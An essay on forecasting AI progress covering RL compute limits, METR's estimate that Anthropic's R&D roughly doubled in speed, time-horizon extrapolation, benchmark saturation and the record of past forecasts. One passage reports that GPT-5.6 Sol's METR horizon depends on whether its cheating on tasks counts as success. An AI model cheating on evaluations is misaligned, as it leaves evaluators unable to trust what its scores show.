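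### How much longer reinforcement learning can grow

The main argument for a slowdown is that reinforcement learning started as a very small share of training computation, so developers could increase it many times over while barely changing the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total computation.

Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's training computation and grows tenfold every six months, while the total grows 4.5-fold a year. After one year its share is 22%. After about 18 months it would take up all the training computation, so its growth would have to slow from 100-fold a year to at most 4.5-fold. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain in scores, the yearly gain from this source would fall by about two-thirds. Progress would continue, but at a pace closer to the one before reasoning models.

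Matheus Popst suggests in a comment on the Alignment Forum that the acceleration may be temporary because developers are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. He adds that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools were helping researchers much. He relies on anecdotes to date when the tools became helpful, but AI assistance is unlikely to explain an acceleration in 2024.

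The argument's arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't establish when the limit will be reached, because developers rarely publish the share of computation they use for reinforcement learning and can also make that training more efficient. They can't easily escape the limit by expanding their total computation faster. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) thought growth in physical computation was unlikely to accelerate significantly, and that improvements in post-training were the most likely to speed up.

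### The jump to Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, a model two months older, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the previous pace, that gain would have taken about six months. Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration depended heavily on where it placed the break in the trend. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

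The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Mythos was a single data point and that outside estimates put it on the existing trend on Epoch AI's public index. The jump might also have come from an increase in computation that Anthropic couldn't sustain. A developer that uses 4.5 times more computation than its usual growth would allow is a year ahead of schedule, and may have to wait for new chips before making another increase of that size. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's size, but Claude Fable 5, which has the same capabilities, costs more per token than Opus 4.8, as one would expect of a larger model.

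A one-off jump should matter less as time passes. Mythos gained about 5.4 points more than the old trend would have produced in two months. METR later estimated that Anthropic had progressed at 1.9 times its old rate for a year, which is about 14 extra points. If the index's units stayed the same between those two analyses, the Mythos jump accounts for roughly two-fifths of the extra progress. Without it, the pace would still have been about 1.5 times the old rate. This calculation is rough, but an unusually large model seems to be only part of the explanation.

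Most of the remaining evidence comes from models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump in capability at Mythos, with no change in the pace of improvement before or after it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He argues that scores from newer internal models no longer fit that explanation. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

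### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that gains could continue or speed up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They also saw internal benchmark scores, spending on computation, and data on pretraining and reinforcement learning. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

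METR's estimates vary with the method. In this table, a factor of 1 means no acceleration:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

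The overall judgment covers well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the index underrated the earlier models, the real acceleration would be smaller than measured.

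METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It saw computation figures for separate parts of training, so it would probably have noticed a surge in the computation used for reinforcement learning. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, with substantial uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. METR thinks causes other than AI's help played a large role in late 2025.

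METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computation for training and experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. The finding concerns technical limits, not decisions such as Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run.

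Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Researchers at both organisations had access to that evidence and were still uncertain how to interpret it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff involved shared the estimate of a doubling.

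Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that disclosing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That risk is real, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment about the causes and bottlenecks.

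In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, according to Brinsa. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

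Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index could double while judgment or originality improves much less.

### What staff surveys can show

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects. In informal Slack polls in October, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's speed-up can differ from the whole company's.

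METR (2026) had raised similar concerns in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, where it criticised a staff survey for its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and its calibration. A careful survey might fix some of those problems, but people are also poor at judging how much time a tool saves them.

METR has measured the effect directly in experiments. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%, and the developers' own estimates of the speed-up were unreliable. In a later study, developers from the original group were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, but both intervals include no effect (METR, 2026). The later study probably missed large gains, because some of the developers and tasks most suited to AI never entered the experiment. The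 tools have also improved a lot since then, so the results are better evidence against trusting self-reports than against a large speed-up today.

Even an accurately measured gain in one person's productivity wouldn't translate directly into faster progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt uses a strict definition of a fourfold speed-up, in which AI is as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. He thought it very unlikely that Mythos had achieved this.

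### When coding stops being the slow part

The amount of code employees produce is a more objective measure than their opinions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools. The company says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

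Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies researchers have become more than twice as productive. He assumes the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree with him, and the size of the gain depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other inputs.

Suppose researchers originally spent half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If every project needs fixed amounts of both, even instant coding could only double their output, because the other work would fill all their time. They would need only twice as much code, so most of an eightfold increase would be wasted. In a more flexible model, output is the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If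 half of that code is padding, the gain falls to √4, or 2.

Researchers also need computation to run their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which the pace of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45.

Labour includes both human and AI work. Research computation is what a company uses to test ideas, as distinct from the final training run. The formula gives these paces for different gains in labour:

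| Gain in research labour | Pace with the same research computation | Pace with twice the research computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 5.4 times |

If all of Anthropic's research labour had grown twelvefold, progress should have been almost four times as fast even without extra computation. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speedup is much closer to the gain from a two- to fourfold increase in labour. The exponents are uncertain, and not every employee uses the best model, but the table is another reason to doubt the polls.

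Tadepalli disputes METR's figure of 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has reason to buy more computation for their experiments. In the first row, AI's labour alone raises the pace by about 46%, and the extra computation supplies the rest of the doubling. He puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half after allowing for this extra computation. His estimate doesn't contradict METR's finding about training computation, because a company can increase the computation for its experiments faster without making its final training runs grow faster.

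The dispute is partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the computation only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still contributed indirectly. The distinction matters more for the future, because AI labour can multiply quickly once a better model exists, while chips and data centres take time to build. On Greenblatt's formula, if AI made research labour another ten times as productive but research computation stayed the same, progress would be only 3.5 times as fast.

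## Extrapolating progress and the record of past forecasts

A formula like Greenblatt's needs figures on research labour and computation that companies rarely publish, so most forecasters extend a trend in test results instead. The arithmetic is simple, but the forecast depends on which trend they choose, how far they extend it, and whether the test can still measure the models by the end of that period.

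### Projecting a 12-hour horizon

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. If the best models' horizon doubles every d days, it will reach 12 × 2^(t/d) hours after t days. On METR's updated tasks, the doubling time was 196.5 days for models released since 2019 and 130.8 days for those released since 2023. The third doubling time in the table, 105 days, is between METR's estimates for models released since 2024 of 88.6 days on the updated tasks and 108.9 days on the original ones.

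| Doubling time | February 2027 | February 2028 | The 2028 figure in 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 43 hours | 158 hours | 4 |
| 130.8 days | 83 hours | 574 hours | 14 |
| 105 days | 134 hours | 1,486 hours | 37 |

The fastest projection is three times the slowest after one year and more than nine times the slowest after two.

The starting point is even less certain than the growth rate. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which at the middle rate becomes 37 to 457 hours after a year. Projections from the same starting point at the fastest and slowest rates would take about two and a quarter years to spread that far apart. Forecasters can reduce this problem by starting from a line fitted through many models instead of one model's result.

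Extending the line also assumes that each doubling is as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by reanalysing METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They let a task's difficulty for AI vary flexibly with the time it takes a person, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method was also better than the standard one at predicting results that hadn't been used to fit it.

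The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) and GPT-5 (214 minutes). Some of the fast growth since 2023 may therefore have come from the tasks, and a forecaster who extends the 130.8-day rate assumes the easy stretch will continue. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but nobody knows how difficulty rises for tasks longer than any in the test.

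Doublings could also get easier. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that few tasks are intrinsically a year long. Debugging one fault is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually splits into smaller jobs. If models can reliably do 80-hour jobs, some of them could act as managers and divide up much larger projects. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months. A reader of an earlier article by Todd objected similarly that junior programmers who can finish multi-week jobs don't automatically become good at guiding a huge project for years.

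Even if we forecast the horizon correctly, its practical effect would be uncertain. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

### Why early data fit both an exponential and an S-curve

No trend can double forever, so many forecasters expect an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A common version is

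h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling and t₀ is the date of fastest growth, when h is half of L. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula is almost exactly an exponential. When h is 1% of the ceiling, an exponential with the same early growth is only 1% higher. At 10% of the ceiling it is 11% higher, and at 50% it is twice as high.

Suppose the horizon has a ceiling of 1,200 hours and an early doubling time of 130.8 days:

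| Years after February 2026 | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 | 83 hours | 78 hours |
| 2 | 574 hours | 391 hours |
| 3 | 3,974 hours | 924 hours |

A year of data couldn't distinguish these curves, because they differ by 6% and METR's interval for a single model can span a factor of twelve. Data that clearly separated them would come too late to help with the forecast.

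In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025. The fitted curve rises fastest on 6 June 2025 and slows after that. They concluded that a plateau might be near, but they also called exponential growth plausible and said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast.

An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the point of fastest growth. METR had put o3, from April 2025, at 1 hour 32 minutes and GPT-5, from August, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Doubling these values gives an implied ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was missing from the data, had already scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that the first model released after the analysis exceeded the predicted plateau.

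Ge and colleagues' fitting method made their curve more likely to show an early plateau. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises errors in its logarithm. With horizons measured in minutes, predicting 150 for a model whose horizon is 120 gives a squared error of 900. Predicting 4 minutes for a model whose horizon is 2 seconds gives a squared error of only about 16, although that prediction is 120 times too high. The last few models therefore largely determined the shape of the curve, and their horizons in hours happened to lie close to a straight line.

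Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation in which overall ability is the product of a base model's ability and the benefit of reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. They proved that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling rate, until the last one levels off. On this view, past growth came from a series of separate inventions, and it will continue only if researchers keep making new ones.

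This version matched METR's projection until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's tasks can't confirm or rule out the levelling off, because they don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Results on other tests are evidence against a general plateau. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects in November as Claude Opus 5.5, which was seven weeks older.

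Forecasters who agree that growth will continue still disagree about its shape. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted four curves to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave very different dates for long horizons:

| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
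| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates imply that "one month" means about 730 hours, not the roughly 170 in a working month. Each interval was calculated as if its own curve were correct, so none covers the full uncertainty. A METR researcher replied that the longer record, back to GPT-2 in 2019, would favor the exponential or a slightly faster power law. The post's writer then refitted the curves to all the data, and they still fit about equally well.

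### Capped scores

A score can't rise above 100%, so steady gains in ability produce uneven gains in score. Suppose a model's log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by 1 every quarter. If its score starts at 5%, it rises to 13%, 28%, 51%, 74% and then 89%. Someone who saw only the first two scores would expect slow progress, while someone who saw only 28% and 51% would expect a nearly perfect score two quarters later.

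Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, blames some of his own forecasting errors on not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not to one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, those three gains are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the record score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 2.0% when its survey of forecasters opened and 40.7% at the end of 2025. The same gain in percentage points in 2026 would have raised the score to 79%, while the same gain in log-odds would have raised it to 96%. Todd reports that models reached 94% by September 2026, so log-odds look like the right choice for extrapolating, assuming the scores come from comparable versions of the test.

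However, o3's result raised the record to 24% soon after the survey opened. If we start from 24% instead of 2%, the two methods give 57% and 60%, both far too low. With so little data, the choice of starting point mattered more than the choice of scale.

Time horizons have no upper limit, but they are also calculated from scores that cannot exceed 100%. *How to game the METR plot* recovers METR's exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy, the task lengths and a fixed slope, without data on which tasks each model passed. A time horizon is therefore largely another way of expressing overall accuracy, and it becomes unstable as accuracy approaches 100%.

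### Tests that wear out

A forecast for several years ahead needs a test that will stay difficult for that long, and few tests do. Stanford HAI reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI. Within months, models have saturated other tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years.

Replacing a test with a harder one makes it easier to distinguish models, but only for a while. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version from 2024. By early 2026, the 15 best models on MMLU-Pro all scored between 87% and about 91%, so it was also becoming less useful for telling them apart.

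Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to report their models' results. Models had scored at least 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. Developers also tended to stop using a benchmark once their models did well on it, so the scores often end before a forecaster can tell whether the remaining errors are disappearing.

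Age matters less in the larger study by Akhtar and colleagues. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. The study left out benchmarks without up-to-date results, which probably makes old benchmarks look more durable than they are. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but there were only four. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

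Flawed questions also lower the highest score a model can legitimately reach, and forecasters need to know by how much. Stanford HAI puts GSM8K's error rate at 42%, but that seems to be the share of flawed questions Truong and colleagues found among the 50 most suspicious, not the rate for the whole test.

### Tests chosen because models fail them

A new benchmark is more useful if current models do badly on it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends designing benchmarks so that frontier models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. It also describes a stricter goal from Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, which is to write questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero.

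This is sensible advice for test designers, but following it makes the latest benchmarks a misleading measure of progress. If researchers keep replacing the tests that models pass with ones they fail, models will always seem to have many serious weaknesses, however much they improve. This can also make progress look very fast, because when models start at 5% on a test, their fastest gains are still to come. Someone who averages the yearly gains on recent tests will therefore overestimate how fast scores will rise on a test where models already get 85%.

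### Leaked answers and longer runs

Contamination, the leaking of test answers into training data, can exaggerate one improvement in scores and understate the next. Suppose a fifth of a test's answers leak, and a model gets all of those questions right and half of the others. It scores 60% instead of 50%. If its successor trains on the same leaked answers and can really solve 60% of the questions, it will score 68%, so a ten-point improvement looks like eight. A forecaster who doesn't know when the leak happened will misjudge both improvements.

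Scores can also rise because models work for longer. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues that, once extra running time helps a model more than it hurts, growth in METR's horizons may partly reflect longer runs. If longer runs produced half of the growth, measured in doublings, and users then refused to pay for even longer ones, the doubling time would rise from 130.8 to 262 days. The horizon would then grow by a factor of 2.6 a year instead of 6.9. The argument doesn't establish the real share. Researchers could measure it by running old and new models with the same budget for each task.

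### Why falling error rates are harder to extend

An index of record scores can't fall, because it counts only the best result so far. A developer's error rate can rise whenever it releases a new model, and hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience have gone both up and down. The rate combines two things that follow different patterns:

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

Accuracy tends to rise from one model to the next, but developers can change the hallucination rate in a single update by making the model guess more or less often.

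By the earlier estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 38 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-6 Astra gave 19. If that trend continued, the next model would give about 10 and the one after it about 5. But the result also depends on how readily the model guesses when it can't answer correctly. If the next model gains another 4 points of accuracy, there will be 33 questions per 100 that it can't answer correctly, down from 37 for Astra. At that accuracy, it will give about 17 wrong answers if it guesses as readily as Astra, about 8 if OpenAI halves the hallucination rate again, and 30 if the rate returns to Sol's 92%.

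The trend gives no reason to choose among them, because they depend on what the developer decides. Users' tolerance for unanswered questions, competition and the scoring rules of popular tests could all affect that decision. A forecast of the hallucination rate alone could come true because a developer released a model that hardly ever answers. Better forecasts would cover accuracy and how often the model guesses separately, or use a net score with a fixed penalty for wrong answers.

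### What forecasters expected for 2025

The forecasting record includes errors in both directions. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey from the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of the year with what happened:

| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
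| FrontierMath | 2.0%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

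These forecasters were close on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and too low on the rest. They were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly, so they don't represent experts in general. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

Epoch AI found the SWE-bench result puzzling. It doubted that faulty questions had held scores near 80%, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of the questions were faulty. OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in at least 16% of the tasks. If models could pass those tasks only by knowing or guessing unstated requirements, an honest score of 88% may have been impossible. The forecasters may therefore have missed because of flaws in the test, even if they judged the models' progress correctly.

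Some respondents expected developers to hide high Cybench scores to avoid scrutiny. They were wrong partly because they misjudged how companies would behave, and fitting a curve to past scores would not have corrected that.

### Forecasts that were too low

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had been closer but still too low. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. What they predicted for six months ahead typically took six to 18 months, and a delay of up to three times the forecast is a significant error for anyone planning around it.

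After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet his forecast for 2026 was lower than what the AI Digest's respondents had predicted for 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

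Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours was closer to the trend. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus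 called it "pure fantasy".

Todd says his early forecasts were too low mainly because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. That was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but a single number halfway between two outcomes will probably be wrong whichever occurs. A wide interval would have expressed this uncertainty better.

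His review covers a single period of fast progress, and the forecasts weren't independent. If one underlying trend raised scores in maths, programming and revenue together, a forecaster who underestimated it would have been too low on all three. A dozen such misses are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting bias than a dozen independent ones would be. Forecasters who now raise all their numbers could overshoot if the trend slows.

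### Forecasts that Cotra revised within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she raised her median because recent growth might be faster than that trend.

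METR then estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally, but she noted that of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. By early March she considered her forecast much too low and guessed that the year-end horizon would be more than 100 hours. With a starting point of 12 hours in early February, the three doubling times in the earlier table give about 38, 69 and 105 hours for the end of December, so her new guess was close to the result for the fastest doubling time.

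It will be hard to say how wrong her first forecast was. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is below her range, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which is far above it. She partly foresaw this problem, doubting that METR could create enough long tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year.

Cotra had also estimated about an 80% chance that AI would do each of five fairly easy tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five hard ones. If those probabilities were right, AI should do about four of the easy tasks and one of the hard ones. In August, she judged in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that models had done or could probably do three of the easy ones: finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple visual novel and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical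 Olympiad. She thought a coherent four-minute video was on track, and was unsure about organising a child's birthday party.

Of the hard tasks, AI came closest to writing a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Models had proved new results, though they might not explain them well enough. Cotra also wouldn't have been very surprised if AI made a convincing short film of more than ten minutes by the end of the year. AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Still, three or four successes with four and a half months left isn't far from what her probabilities implied.

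She disclosed two weaknesses in her scoring. She relied heavily on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the outcomes, and Fable at first counted the video task as done, although the best examples the models could find were much simpler scenes. She had also chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favors AI.

### Overestimates and failed plateaus

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the overall pace. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described. At that rate, a development it placed three years ahead would take 3.3 to 4.3 years. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Revenue is the only forecast on which Todd thinks he might have been too optimistic. He predicted $225 billion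 across the leading companies by the end of the year, though he says the outcome is still within his forecast interval.

Predictions of a plateau have often failed in other fields. Astral Codex Ten cites the *World Energy Outlook*, an annual energy report that repeatedly forecast that growth in solar power would level off, when in fact it continued at the same rate. The article accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but argues that forecasters have no good reason to expect the slowdown to begin just as they make their forecast. Solar power is a hand-picked example, though, and the argument doesn't show that AI progress will continue for any particular length of time.

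The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Whether this is good depends on how likely the events seemed at the time, since getting about half right would be impressive for long shots but poor for near-certainties.

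### Making a forecast that others can check

A forecaster should begin by specifying the test, including its version, grader, prompt, scaffold and reasoning effort. For example, they could predict the percentage of AA-Omniscience version 1.1 questions that Google's most capable public model on 1 December 2027 will answer wrongly, at maximum reasoning effort and with today's grader. A forecast that "hallucinations will halve by the end of 2027" is too vague to check. The forecaster should also predict the model's accuracy, so that a model that merely abstains more often doesn't count as one that knows more. They should decide in advance what to do if Artificial Analysis retires that version, such as rerunning the old questions or voiding the forecast.

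The forecast then needs an interval. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours was useful because she could use it to judge how surprised to be by a higher result. An interval should allow for error in both the current measurement and the trend. For the 12-hour horizon, measurement error alone spans a factor of twelve.

To choose the interval, the forecaster should fit several curves to older results and check how well each predicts newer results left out of the fit, as Epoch AI did for its capability indices. If two curves do about equally well but disagree about the future, the interval should cover both. It also helps to name the evidence that would decide between them. In the spring of 2026, Todd listed signs to watch over the next three months, including whether Claude Mythos would reach a six-hour horizon at 80% success and whether the next one or two big models would also be above the trend.

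The last step is to score the result with a rule that rewards honest probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and states that probability, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty instead raises it to 0.20, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Intervals need a similar check over many forecasts, since about eight in ten outcomes should fall inside 80% intervals. Three of five outcomes fell inside Todd's intervals, but five forecasts are too few to show much.

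Scoring a simple rule, such as extending the last two years' trend, on the same questions also shows whether the forecaster's judgment was any more accurate than the rule.
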